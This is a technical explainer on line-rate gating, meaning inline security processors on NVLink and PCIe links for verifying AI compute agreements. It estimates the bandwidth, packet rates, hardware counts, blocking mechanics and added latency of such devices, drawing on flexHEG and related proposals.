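# Latency, bandwidth and power overheads of line-rate gating on NVLink and PCIe

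## What is line-rate gating, and what hardware does it involve?

Line-rate gating is a proposed way of governing AI chips through the links that carry data in and out of them. All traffic on a link passes through a security processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it. "Line rate" means the full speed of the link, so a device works at line rate if it never slows the link down. Firewalls have done a similar job on ordinary networks for decades, but an AI chip's links carry far more data, and the programs that use them tolerate much less delay.

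Interest in the technique arises because a government that agrees to limit AI training wants evidence that other governments keep to the same limit, but no AI developer wants foreign inspectors reading its code and data. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, proposed a hardware solution. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller version, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could encrypt and authenticate outgoing data. It could also sign claims, for instance that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about the model. If the owner failed to install a required update, which might fall due every three months,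 the processor could stop the chip from operating.

### Inside a server and a rack

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in modern AI models. Most accelerators in use are graphics processors (GPUs) designed by NVIDIA. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the GPU die and hold the model's parameters and intermediate results. A host processor, an ordinary CPU, loads programs and data onto the accelerator, and a network card links the server to the rest of the data centre.

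NVIDIA's NVL72 is an example of how these parts fit together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes it as one or two liquid-cooled racks with 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each of the eighteen compute trays holds two boards, and each board has two GPUs, a Grace host processor and two network cards. NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary link between GPUs, connects the compute trays to nine NVLink switches in separate trays, and every GPU can reach every other at high speed through those switches.

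A GPU's busiest connection is to its own memory. On the H100, the generation before Blackwell, this connection moves about 3 TB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for NVLink and 128 GB/s for PCIe. NVLink carries the data that GPUs in the same group exchange while they work on one model, mostly partial results. PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices, carries programs and data from the host, reads and writes to storage, and the traffic of the network cards. In the NVL72, the Grace processors connect to their GPUs over a chip-to-chip form of NVLink instead, which leaves PCIe mainly to the network cards and drives. The network cards connect to the cluster network. Its backend, InfiniBand or Ethernet over optical cable, joins the racks, and a separate frontend connects to the internet and to stored files such as snapshots of a model.

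Much of the traffic between GPUs consists of collectives, operations in which many GPUs exchange or combine data. If four GPUs hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, an all-reduce leaves each with the sum, 10. Training typically needs this at every step, because each copy of the model computes corrections (gradients) from its own share of the data, and all copies must apply the same total. An all-gather gives every GPU the pieces that the others hold. A reduce-scatter sums the data but gives each GPU only a slice of the result. A collective finishes only when its slowest GPU does, so a delay on one link can hold up the whole group.

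Running a finished model (inference) needs much less communication between servers than training it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients total 1.34 TB, and a node that sends and receives that much every ten seconds averages about 260 GB/s. A 72-GPU node that only answers users' requests needs about 1.4 MB/s to pass text in and out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call these estimates imprecise, but the two rates differ by five orders of magnitude, so even large errors would not close the gap. This difference is a large part of why the links look like a good place to monitor a cluster.

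### From voltages to packets

A link consists of lanes, each of which is a pair of serial channels, one in each direction. A full-width PCIe slot has sixteen lanes. Inside a chip, data moves in parallel over many slower wires, so a circuit at each end of a lane, called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), converts parallel data into a fast serial signal and back.

PCIe Gen5 uses two voltage levels, so each symbol carries one bit. PCIe Gen6 and recent versions of NVLink use four levels (PAM4), so each symbol carries two bits. PAM4 doubles the data rate at the same symbol rate, but neighbouring levels are only a third as far apart, so noise that would be harmless on a two-level link can cause errors. PAM4 links therefore use forward error correction, which adds extra bits that let the receiver repair some errors without retransmission.

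Copper also weakens the signal. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, puts the loss on a 224 Gb/s PAM4 channel at up to 45 dB, so as little as one thirty-thousandth of the sender's power may reach the other end. Signal processing has to correct for this loss before the bits can be inspected. A device in the middle of the link therefore needs that signal processing, and a SerDes facing each way, before it can do any security work. A chip that only recovers the bits and sends them on as a clean signal is called a retimer.

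Data travels in packets, each with a header that holds addresses and other control information and a payload that holds the data. PCIe Gen6 places packets in flits, which are fixed-size blocks of 256 bytes that also carry error correction and checks. A packet can start in one flit and end in the next, so a device on the link must recover the flits and reassemble the packets before it can read them. Headers need to be inspected as well as payloads because a cheater could hide messages in header fields, as Cankaya points out.

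### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne call a flexHEG component on the main data path an "interlock". In their sketch, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through the interlock, and both sit in the same secure enclosure. The enclosure might hold several accelerators.

A monitoring chip could instead sit outside the data path, where it could measure the accelerator's power draw, read the accelerator's memory from a spare PCIe slot, or replace the server's existing management module. Petrie and Aarne consider all of these options, but worry that an attacker may find it easier to feed false readings to such a chip than to a device that the workload has to pass through. A device on the data path can also observe how accelerators work together. A single accelerator may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication whatever the cluster is computing, and the larger computation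 is visible only in the traffic between chips. An interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, which helps if the chip's designer will not share its internals.

Petrie and Aarne's worked example counts the operations behind a trained model. Each interlock logs its own accelerator's operations and puts the entire log in front of any data it sends. An interlock that receives data adds any new sources to its own log and, for sources already there, keeps the higher count. Keeping a separate entry for each source prevents double counting when data goes back and forth between two chips. For a million sources the log is roughly 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically transmit. That is fair for gigabyte-sized transfers, but many collective messages are far smaller. Putting 30 MB in front of each of them would overwhelm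 the link, so a practical version would probably have to send only the changes.

They name four places for an interlock: a block of circuitry on the accelerator die, a chiplet (a small separate die) near it, a part of the high-bandwidth memory, or a separate component that works as a network relay or switch. The closer the interlock is to the die, the faster it must run and the less delay it can add. For a first effort by third parties, they favour a modified network card, because operators can swap the card without redesigning the accelerator and because modern cards already contain encryption engines and programmable processors. However, NVLink traffic never reaches the network card, so in an NVL72 such an interlock would miss everything the 72 GPUs exchange with each other. Covering that traffic would require a gate on NVLink or an enclosure around the whole NVLink group.

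Petrie and Aarne concede that an interlock anywhere on the data path must meet higher performance requirements than a passive measuring device, and that operators may have to upgrade it as links get faster. Ideally, they suggest, the guarantee processor would have direct access to a simple component on the path, such as a buffer, and control over the encryption hardware, without having to implement the rest of the fast circuitry. An easier version would only read the buffer and leave encryption out.

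### Inspecting, encrypting and blocking

Proposals often bundle these three functions into one device, but they cost very different amounts.

A processor can inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues to its destination, and it can skip most of the traffic if a random sample is enough. Copying is easy on optical fibre, where a passive splitter diverts part of the light to a second receiver, though this weakens the signal on the main line. Cankaya estimates that installing optical taps of this kind on a data centre's internal networks would have an upfront cost of 0.2 to 1.5% of the cost of the whole data centre, assuming random sampling instead of full capture. Copper links, including NVLink inside an NVL72, cannot be split this way. Cankaya describes two alternatives for them. The switch vendor could add a port to its chip that copies out sampled traffic without delaying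 the original, or a retimer vendor could expose the bits that its chip recovers, which would add delay. Either option would need the vendor's cooperation and at least a year of work before manufacturing starts.

Encryption has to process every byte, so sampling cannot reduce the work, but some of it can be done in advance. With AES-GCM, the standard cipher mode for this purpose, the sender can compute the key stream before the data arrives and then only has to combine the two. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would still take the equivalent of roughly 3% of the chip's computing power. Encryption also interferes with collective operations. Some switches can sum data as it passes through, but to sum encrypted data a switch would need the keys and would have to become a flexHEG device itself. Petrie and Aarne offer a lighter scheme that authenticates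 only a pseudo-random subset of blocks. It reduces the load by whatever factor the designer chooses, but it does not keep the data confidential, and an altered block may go undetected.

Blocking adds very little overhead if the decision is made before any data is sent. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed protocol, someone first declares which devices may send data to which. Each guarantee processor then generates a session key for its own output, encrypts that key with the public keys of the approved recipients and sends it to them. An unapproved chip cannot decrypt the data, and no device has to check individual packets. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, see encrypted links as a way to limit how many accelerators can join a cluster.

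A bandwidth cap also needs little hardware beyond a byte counter. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, a cap of 1 MB/s between servers kept ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers synchronise only once every few hundred steps. It cut a run's traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, which still takes more than a day to send at 1 MB/s.

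Decisions about content add the most overhead. If the device must check data before letting it through, it has to store the data during the check, which delays every message. The operation-counting scheme reduces this delay by including an allowance for upcoming operations in the log that precedes a stream. The interlock halts the stream only if the count exceeds the allowance. Designers must also decide what happens when the device itself fails. A fail-closed device stops traffic when it breaks or cannot verify the traffic, so a broken interlock can take a working accelerator out of service.

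Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put the active equipment on the frontend network, where volumes are low, rather than on these links. The backend is sensitive to delay, and devices that rewrite packets there would hurt performance. Cankaya also doubts that rival states could ever prove a shared chip free of hidden flaws, and would have each side check the other's hardware. Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful on that point and suggest open designs, physical scans of randomly chosen chips, and several processors from different manufacturers that vote on each action. Both proposals treat the fast internal links as the hard case for speed, but they differ on whether gating them is worth the trouble.

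### What would count as a significant burden

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for flexHEG. Several concern overhead, but none of these has a numerical target. The hardware should add minimal power consumption and ideally suit both air and liquid cooling. It should not significantly worsen interconnect latency or throughput "for relevant workloads". Reliability should not fall substantially, which designers could ensure by allowing regular maintenance or by configuring systems to tolerate partial failure.

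A rough guess in a footnote puts the threshold for a significant burden at a 1 to 2% increase in cost in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation requires the device, and 20% with high-level buy-in. A device that adds 4% would therefore be too expensive for a developer who adopts it voluntarily but acceptable under a legal mandate. Cankaya's targets for network taps fall in a similar range, below 5% in the research note and below 10% in the working paper, and ideally below 1% in both. All of these figures are judgements about what buyers and governments would tolerate, and none has a derivation.

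The footnote concerns cost, so delay and power have to be converted into cost. Slower training converts almost directly, because a run that takes 2% longer needs 2% more accelerator time for the same result. A 2% increase in power, which would be 24 W for a Blackwell B200 that gives off up to 1,200 W, adds less than 2% to the total bill because electricity is only part of what an accelerator costs. The extra power matters more where a data centre has already reached the limit of its power supply, because accelerators can't use the power that the interlock draws.

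### What existed by late 2026

No one appears to have published measurements of an inline security processor on NVLink. The one flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power from outside the accelerator. It is not on the data path, so it does not measure the delay or bandwidth loss that an interlock would cause.

Most of the practical work since then has concerned the cluster network. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* benchmarks one form of inspection, computing short fingerprints (hashes) of traffic, on a CPU and on a DPU (a network card with its own processors). According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo has also used DPUs to limit bandwidth at the level of a server tray, and both Amodo and Ulyssean have prototyped physical network taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own test bed had two servers, each with two A100 GPUs and no NVLink, connected by 100 Gb/s Ethernet. Their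 software exported readings from the servers' traffic counters every 15 seconds and did not sit in the traffic's path.

Other devices exist as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic and process it for later verification. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (ICML 2026) proposes sending all traffic from a group of isolated servers through a "verifier interlock" that records cryptographic commitments to it. Cankaya reports that the most advanced device so far for removing hidden messages from packets is a reprogrammed network switch, and that nobody has yet built such a device on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits that would be easier to secure.

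Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2025, they thought a third-party project could deploy within two to four years if integration was straightforward. They estimated that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace older chips in frontier development, so only a retrofit could have met the 2027 target.

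The components of an interlock, at least, are on the market. Retimers and switches already handle NVLink and PCIe signals at full speed, and network cards encrypt up to 800 Gb/s each way. In confidential computing mode, NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt PCIe traffic and, from Blackwell on, NVLink traffic. For now, estimates of an interlock's overheads have to start from those products.

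## How much data must the processor handle, and how closely can it look?

A Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB/s over NVLink while receiving another 900 GB/s, and an inline processor has to keep up with both streams. Rubin, the next generation, doubles both rates. PCIe is far slower, so a gate there is much easier to build.

| Link | Lanes | Speed per lane, each way | Total bandwidth | Each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
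| PCIe Gen5 x16 | 16 | 32 Gb/s | 128 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| PCIe Gen6 x16 | 16 | 64 Gb/s | 256 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| NVLink 4 (Hopper, e.g. H100) | 36 | 100 Gb/s | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | 36 | 200 Gb/s | 1,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin) | 72 | 200 Gb/s | 3,600 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

The NVLink totals come from NVIDIA's product page. The Gen6 figures come from an announcement by PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, in insideHPC's *PCI-SIG Releases PCIe 6.0 Specification* (2022). Each Hopper GPU has eighteen NVLinks, each with two 100 Gb/s lanes. According to Finn's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*, Blackwell uses the same layout with lanes twice as fast.

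Rubin doubles NVLink bandwidth with the same number of copper wires. Earlier NVLink lanes used one pair of wires for each direction. On NVLink 6, both ends transmit at once over a single pair, and each receiver subtracts a copy of its own side's signal to recover the other side's. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) note in *Vera Rubin* that a slight delay in generating that copy can make the link fail.

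These are all raw rates. On PCIe Gen6, packets fill only 236 of the 256 bytes in each flit, which leaves about 118 GB/s of usable bandwidth each way, according to Lockwood's *PCIe Gen6*.

The table also leaves out the chip-to-chip NVLink between the host processors and the GPUs in an NVL72. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists this link at 900 GB/s on Blackwell and 1,800 GB/s on Rubin. A processor that gates everything entering and leaving the GPU must therefore handle 50% more data than the NVLink rows show.

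### Bytes and packets per clock cycle

A Blackwell GPU's NVLink carries 900 GB/s in each direction, so a gate clocked at 1 GHz must take in, process and pass on 900 bytes per cycle in each direction. FPGA designs usually run at a few hundred megahertz and need a wider datapath, which at 500 MHz must handle 1,800 bytes per cycle.

A designer would probably not build one pipeline that wide. The GPU's eighteen links each carry 50 GB/s each way, so eighteen separate pipelines of 50 bytes would do the same job with much easier wiring. But this split makes it harder to read what the GPUs are exchanging. According to Lockwood, each GPU in an NVL72 has one link to each of the eighteen switch chips. If software spreads a 1 MB block evenly over the links, each pipeline receives about 56 kB. The processor can still count bytes by adding up eighteen totals, but to check the contents it would have to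 put the pieces back together.

The number of packets matters as well as the number of bytes, because each packet has a header to read. PCIe headers are about 16 bytes. For NVLink, the best public guide is Danskin and Foley's 2016 slides on the first generation, which describe packets with up to sixteen data flits. The largest transfer is 256 bytes, which implies 16-byte flits. With one header flit, a full packet is then 272 bytes. The estimates below assume that later generations of NVLink still use a 16-byte header. They ignore NVLink's other overheads, so they are probably a little high.

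| Link | Bytes per cycle at 1 GHz, each way | Packets per second each way, 64-byte payloads | Packets per second each way, 256-byte payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen5 x16 | 64 | 0.7 billion | 0.2 billion |
| PCIe Gen6 x16 | 128 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 billion |
| NVLink 4 | 450 | 5.6 billion | 1.7 billion |
| NVLink 5 | 900 | 11.3 billion | 3.3 billion |
| NVLink 6 | 1,800 | 22.5 billion | 6.6 billion |

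With small packets, a gate on a Blackwell GPU's NVLink would have to read about 11 headers per nanosecond in each direction, or about 23 billion per second in total. Switch chips already handle more than that. A 2025 networking presentation from MOREnet lists NVIDIA's Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch at 66.5 billion packets per second. At the switch's full incoming bandwidth, that is one packet for every 48 bytes, so it can keep up even when packets are very small.

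### How many chips one GPU would need

A gate has transceivers facing both ways, so it needs twice the link's capacity. For one Blackwell GPU, that is 72 lanes of 200 Gb/s, or 14.4 Tb/s in each direction.

A single chip can hold this many transceivers, as NVIDIA's own switch chips do. The Blackwell-generation NVLink switch chip has 72 ports and a total bandwidth of 7.2 TB/s, according to Converge Digest's *Think of NVIDIA Blackwell as a Platform*. A gate would use eighteen ports facing the GPU and eighteen facing the switches, so one chip of this class could serve two GPUs. Such a chip would not be cheap, because the NVIDIA die measures 800 mm², close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece.

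The NVLink 6 switch chip has the same total capacity, as Chu and colleagues report, so each Rubin GPU would need its own chip. An NVL72 rack has 18 switch chips in the Blackwell version and 36 in the Rubin version. Gating every GPU would add 36 chips to the Blackwell rack and 72 to the Rubin rack, tripling the number of large NVLink chips in each. A gate could be somewhat simpler than a switch, since it doesn't need the crossbar that connects any port to any other.

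Ethernet chips have even more transceivers. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 has 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s, and on lane count alone it could gate seven Blackwell GPUs. But its circuits process Ethernet packets, so it is only evidence of how many transceivers a custom chip could fit.

FPGAs are the natural choice for a prototype, but they are much more limited. AMD's Versal Premium family, among the largest, offers roughly 9 Tb/s of transceiver bandwidth each way, on lanes of up to about 112 Gb/s. A single FPGA could just about supply the 7.2 Tb/s that one Hopper GPU needs. One Blackwell GPU would need at least two. More seriously, its 200 Gb/s lanes are too fast for these transceivers, so each lane would first have to pass through a gearbox, a chip that splits a fast lane into slower ones. Some Ethernet cables already contain gearboxes, but nobody appears to sell one for NVLink. Rubin would need at least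 four FPGAs per GPU, plus a special circuit for its two-way signalling.

PCIe is less demanding than NVLink. A gate on a Gen6 x16 link needs about 2 Tb/s each way, which is well within the capacity of one large FPGA.

A device with enough transceivers can still fall short of line rate. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Routable PCIe Performance for Composable Infrastructures*, tested a commercial system that connects servers to devices in a separate chassis through external PCIe switches. The external switch forwarded data more slowly than the server's internal one, and bandwidth fell by 30.4% from host to device and by 6.9% from device to host. The system used older PCIe Gen3 links and was built for flexibility, so these percentages should not carry over to a purpose-built gate.

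### From counting bytes to parsing contents

Counting bytes is the useful inspection that takes the least computation. On first-generation NVLink, as on PCIe, each packet's header contains the packet's length, so the processor needs one addition per packet and can ignore the payload. It cannot count flits instead, because a PCIe Gen6 link keeps sending empty flits when it has no data.

Filtering on headers and addresses takes a table lookup for each packet. Eleven billion lookups per second, spread over eighteen pipelines, is about 0.6 per cycle in each, which ordinary on-chip memory can handle. NVIDIA's hardware already does some of this filtering. The Hopper-generation switch chip can divide its ports into isolated networks, and NVIDIA lists firewalls inside the GPU that act on address translation. This kind of filter shows which devices exchange data and how much, but it can't distinguish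 a gradient from a stolen copy of a model's parameters.

Hashing is the first level of inspection that has to read every byte, so it needs correspondingly more circuitry. SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes data in 64-byte blocks and takes 64 rounds per block. A simple engine that does one round per cycle therefore processes one byte per cycle, and a Blackwell gate would need 900 such engines for each direction. Faster engines do more rounds per cycle but use proportionally more circuitry. SHA-256 also has to process the blocks of a message in order, so the designer must split the traffic into many independent streams and then hash the results together. Simpler checksums need much less circuitry, but a cheater can forge them.

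Sampling makes this practical. If the processor hashes one packet in a thousand, it needs to handle only 0.9 bytes per cycle each way on average, and a single simple engine per direction is enough. Whether sampling catches a cheater depends on how much the cheater has to send. The chance that the processor misses all *k* forbidden packets is 0.999 to the power *k*. For 3,000 packets that is about 5%, and 3,000 full packets are less than a microsecond of traffic at Blackwell's full speed, so a training run that breaks the rules could hardly avoid detection. A cheater who needs to send only one packet, such as a short encryption key, would escape detection 99.9% of the time. The choice of packets must also be unpredictable, or the cheater will use the ones the processor skips.

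Parsing contents is the most demanding of all, only partly because of bandwidth. NVLink traffic consists largely of reads and writes to memory addresses, while the names and shapes of the data exist only in software. NVIDIA, comparing NVLink with ordinary networks, places communication libraries and AI frameworks in the upper layers. To identify a run of bytes as the gradient of a particular model layer, the processor would need a map from addresses to data. The inspected party's own software supplies that map, so the processor would have to check the map as well.

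The processor would also have very little time per byte. BlueField-4, NVIDIA's latest DPU, encrypts at up to 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s, and has 64 processor cores for other work. If the cores had to examine all the traffic in one direction, each would handle about 1.6 GB/s, which at an assumed 3 GHz leaves roughly two clock cycles per byte. The device couldn't store all the traffic to examine later either, because writing 100 GB/s from each direction to memory and reading it back takes 400 GB/s, and BlueField-4's memory provides 250 GB/s. Blackwell's NVLink is nine times as fast as BlueField-4's network port.

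The processor cannot recompute the accelerator's work at full rate to check that the contents are correct. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, or about 2,200 for each byte its NVLink can carry. A processor that repeated them all would need as much computing power as the H100. Detailed checks therefore have to use small samples, and probably have to run somewhere other than on the link. If the two ends already encrypt their traffic, a processor without the keys can only count the traffic and do some filtering.

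### Reading a buffer instead of the link

Most of the hardware described so far is there to receive a fast signal and resend it. In Petrie and Aarne's lighter design, the processor only reads a buffer on the data path and does no encryption, so it doesn't have to receive and resend the signal.

They do not say which buffer, but an obvious candidate is the retransmission buffer, where a sender on NVLink or PCIe keeps a copy of everything it has sent until the other end acknowledges it. A security processor with a second read port on this buffer would get clean bytes without its own transceivers and without delaying the traffic. It would have to read the data before it was overwritten. In *PCIe 7.0 Specification*, a set of slides that also covers Gen6, Das Sharma (2023) puts a retry at about 100 ns. At 128 GB/s the link sends about 13 kB in that time, so a buffer of roughly that size would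 be overwritten about every 100 ns. The processor could easily copy a random packet now and then, but copying everything would again require the full 900 bytes per cycle on NVLink.

The buffer is inside someone else's chip, so the design depends on the cooperation of the GPU, switch or network card maker. It is also weaker, because a processor that can only read data can't stop it unless the chip also lets the processor pause the port. Without encryption, an attacker could alter the data on the wire after it leaves the buffer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices could instead compare logs of what each accelerator holds in memory, which would reveal a mismatch afterwards. That is enough for many verification purposes, because the aim is to detect cheating.

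### Blocking on a link that must not lose packets

A firewall on an office network can block a packet by dropping it. The network is designed to tolerate some packet loss, and the sender either tries again or gives up. PCIe and NVLink are not designed this way, and the programs that use them rely on everything arriving.

PCIe avoids losses with credits. The receiver tells the sender how much buffer space it has, and the sender transmits only what will fit. If noise damages a packet, the link sends it again. It also resends packets that vanish entirely, as Das Sharma notes, so a gate that merely deletes a packet will receive the same one again. After a few failed attempts, the link stops and retrains.

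To block anything, the gate must therefore act as a proper endpoint on both sides, acknowledging the packet and then discarding it. On Gen6 it must also rebuild the flit around the gap and recompute the checks. If the blocked packet was a read request, the device that sent it waits for a reply that never comes. By default, the device times out after between 50 microseconds and 50 milliseconds and reports an error. Many servers use downstream port containment, which automatically disables a link when it detects an error that the hardware cannot correct. A single blocked read can therefore make a GPU unreachable until software cleans up and restores the link.

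Blocked writes are more dangerous because they may cause no error. An ordinary PCIe write gets no reply, so the sender carries on as if the data had arrived, and the receiver computes with whatever was in its memory before. In a training run, this could corrupt the model without anyone noticing. PCIe has since added unordered I/O, a type of traffic in which writes get a reply, but both devices and everything between them must support it.

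The PCIe standard includes two cleaner ways to refuse a request, both of which affect only the offending request. For a forbidden read, the gate can immediately return an error reply so that the requesting device doesn't have to wait for a timeout, although a driver that doesn't expect this error may still reset the device. For a write, the gate can pass the packet on with a flag that marks its data as bad, and the receiver can discard it.

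Alternatively, the gate can withhold credits. The sender then stops without losing data and resumes when the credits do. Hou and colleagues found that PCIe switches and adapters buffer little data, so a shortage of credits at one point quickly slows everything behind it, back to the source. Withholding credits is therefore effective but imprecise. PCIe issues them by channel and packet type, not by destination, so permitted traffic gets stuck behind forbidden traffic. A pause longer than the timeout also causes the same errors as a dropped read. Withholding credits suits a brief hold, or a complete shutdown in which errors no longer matter.

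Throttling uses the same mechanism more gently. To hold a Gen6 x16 link to 1% of its speed, the gate would release credit for 256 bytes every 200 ns. Every request still completes, so the software runs as if it had a very slow link. This looks like the best option on PCIe for enforcing a limit on communication between accelerators. The gate needs only a counter and a timer, and a mistaken decision slows the operator's job but doesn't crash it.

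Dropping packets is riskier on NVLink. It resends damaged packets on each link, but NVIDIA left out end-to-end retry, adaptive routing and packet reordering to make room for more ports. If a gate acknowledges a packet and then discards it, nothing else will resend it. NVIDIA has not published what the GPU does in that case, and the safest assumption is that the job fails. Blocking on NVLink would work better before any data flows. On Hopper's multi-server version, software sets up each connection through a call at run time, and a security processor with authority over that step could refuse the connection without losing a packet.

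### NVLink's closed protocol

The analysis so far assumes that the gate can interpret the packets. That assumption is reasonable for PCIe, since any company can join PCI-SIG and get the full specification, but NVIDIA has never published a full specification for NVLink.

The 2016 slides remain the most detailed public account of the format. Danskin and Foley describe two optional flits besides the header and data flits. One holds information that several commands are likely to share, such as the upper part of an address, and the other belongs to a single command. Each packet has a 25-bit checksum that covers its own header and the *previous* packet's payload, which lets the receiver determine a packet's length sooner. A gate that removed a packet would therefore have to recompute the checksum in the next one. It might also have to keep information from earlier packets to interpret an address.

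It is unclear how much of this still holds, because NVIDIA has since changed the signalling, added forward error correction and introduced a new addressing scheme for links between servers. NVIDIA describes the electrical interface of the Hopper generation as compatible with 400 Gb/s Ethernet and InfiniBand, but describes the data link and transport layers only as custom hardware and firmware. An outside company could probably recover the bits from a Hopper link with standard parts, but would then have to reverse-engineer their meaning. On Rubin, even recovering the bits requires a transceiver that nobody else is known to sell for this purpose.

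NVLink Fusion, a licensing programme that NVIDIA announced in May 2025, opens NVLink to some other chipmakers. Finn describes two ways to take part. A company can attach its own CPU to NVIDIA's GPUs over the chip-to-chip link, as Fujitsu, Qualcomm and Intel have agreed to do. Or it can build an NVLink chiplet into its own accelerator and connect that to NVIDIA's switches, as Amazon plans to do with Trainium4.

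Both routes put the licensee's chip at the end of a link. A gate would have to sit in the middle, and none of the announced partners is building one. Two NVLink chiplets placed back to back might in principle form a relay, but NVIDIA would have to license that use, and the chiplets would have to expose enough of each packet to inspect. NVIDIA has announced neither. Fusion is more useful to companies that design their own accelerators. Amazon, for example, could place a security processor between Trainium4's computing circuits and the NVLink chiplet, where it would handle data in a format Amazon designed. That would not gate NVIDIA's GPUs, so gating most of the AI chips that a treaty would need to cover would still depend on NVIDIA's cooperation.

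In April 2025, a consortium that includes AMD, Intel, Google and Microsoft published the first specification for UALink, an open alternative to NVLink. UALink uses lanes of 200 Gb/s and moves 64 to 256 bytes per transaction, so a gate would face much the same packet rates as on Blackwell, but the gate's designers could look up what each field means. No UALink switch had shipped by mid-2026. In the meantime, AMD's Helios racks are to carry UALink traffic through Broadcom's Ethernet switches.

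## How much delay does an extra device on the link add?

A gate that works at line rate still delays traffic, because every bit has to cross the chip. On PCIe, the fastest retimers, which forward bits without reading them, add up to about 12 ns each way. A gate that reads packet headers could in principle add only about 30 ns, but today's PCIe switches, which do similar work, add roughly 110 ns. A gate that holds a large message until it has checked all of it can add microseconds. For comparison, a signal takes about 5 ns to travel through a metre of copper cable.

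### What happens to a bit inside the gate

A bit arrives at the gate as a weak, smeared-out voltage. The receiving SerDes boosts the frequencies that the copper has weakened most. The link has no separate wire for the clock, so the SerDes then recovers the sender's clock from changes in the signal and uses it to sample each symbol at the right moment. Some receivers do all this with analogue circuits. Others convert the voltage to numbers first, which adds about 5 ns according to *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (2023). CXL is a protocol that gives processors access to extra memory over PCIe's physical wiring, so its delays are a good guide to PCIe's.

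Next, the gate has to line up the sixteen lanes of a full-width link. They differ slightly in length, so the gate holds the early bits until the late ones arrive. It also has to move the data from the sender's clock to its own. This is quick if both devices share a reference clock, as they usually do inside one chassis, and takes about 4 ns longer if they don't.

*An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* reports that on Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processors, data takes 21 ns to travel from a port's pins to the chip's internal logic and back out with a shared clock. The physical layer, which covers the steps above plus the transmitting SerDes, takes about 15 ns of that. Checksums, credits, and unpacking and repacking packets take the remaining 6 ns or so. Data crossing a gate enters through one port and leaves through another, so it should take about the same time.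 But Intel's ports are unusually fast because they omit several steps of a standard PCIe port and skip the alignment buffer when the lanes are less than half a clock cycle apart.

On Gen6, error correction adds further delay. The gate can't check a flit until all 256 bytes have arrived, which takes 2 ns on sixteen lanes but 32 ns on a single lane. Repairing errors and verifying the checksum should take another 1 to 2 ns, according to Das Sharma's *PCI Express® 6.0* (2021), a slide deck that predates the finished standard. PCIe keeps this stage short by using a weak code and resending whatever the code can't repair. Das Sharma calculates that about five flits in a million need resending. Delaying those few by 100 ns is better than using the stronger codes of ordinary networks, which delay every packet by 150 ns or more.

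Error correction is the biggest unknown for NVLink. Hopper's NVLink signalling is compatible with 400 Gb/s Ethernet. If NVLink also used that standard's error-correcting code, each 5,440-bit block would take about 14 ns just to arrive over one of Blackwell's 400 Gb/s links. In Das Sharma's comparison, the transmitter and receiver of a networking link together take more than 20 ns without error correction and more than 100 ns with it. NVIDIA has not published enough about NVLink's code for a precise estimate, so a gate that reads NVLink headers might add as little as 30 ns or well over 100 ns.

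The gate can apply its rules once it has a clean packet. A 16-byte header takes a fraction of a nanosecond to arrive on a wide link, so the gate spends most of the time looking up the header in a table and scheduling the packet. *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* allows 10 ns per round trip for this work inside a switch, or 5 ns each way. An FPGA running at 250 to 500 MHz would take two to four times as long as a 1 GHz chip for the same number of steps. On Blackwell's NVLink, an FPGA would also need a gearbox on each side, and each gearbox would probably add at least as much delay as a retimer.

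### A budget for four devices

The table applies these figures to a PCIe Gen6 x16 link with a shared clock. All values are in nanoseconds, one way.

| Stage | Plain retimer | Header filter | Encryptor | Gate that holds 4 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving SerDes and clock recovery | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lane alignment and change of clock | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flit arrival, error correction, checksum | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
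| Unpacking and repacking packets | – | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Decision logic | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cipher | – | – | 10 | – |
| Waiting for the rest of the message | – | – | – | 32 |
| Transmitting SerDes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **12** | **30** | **40** | **62** |

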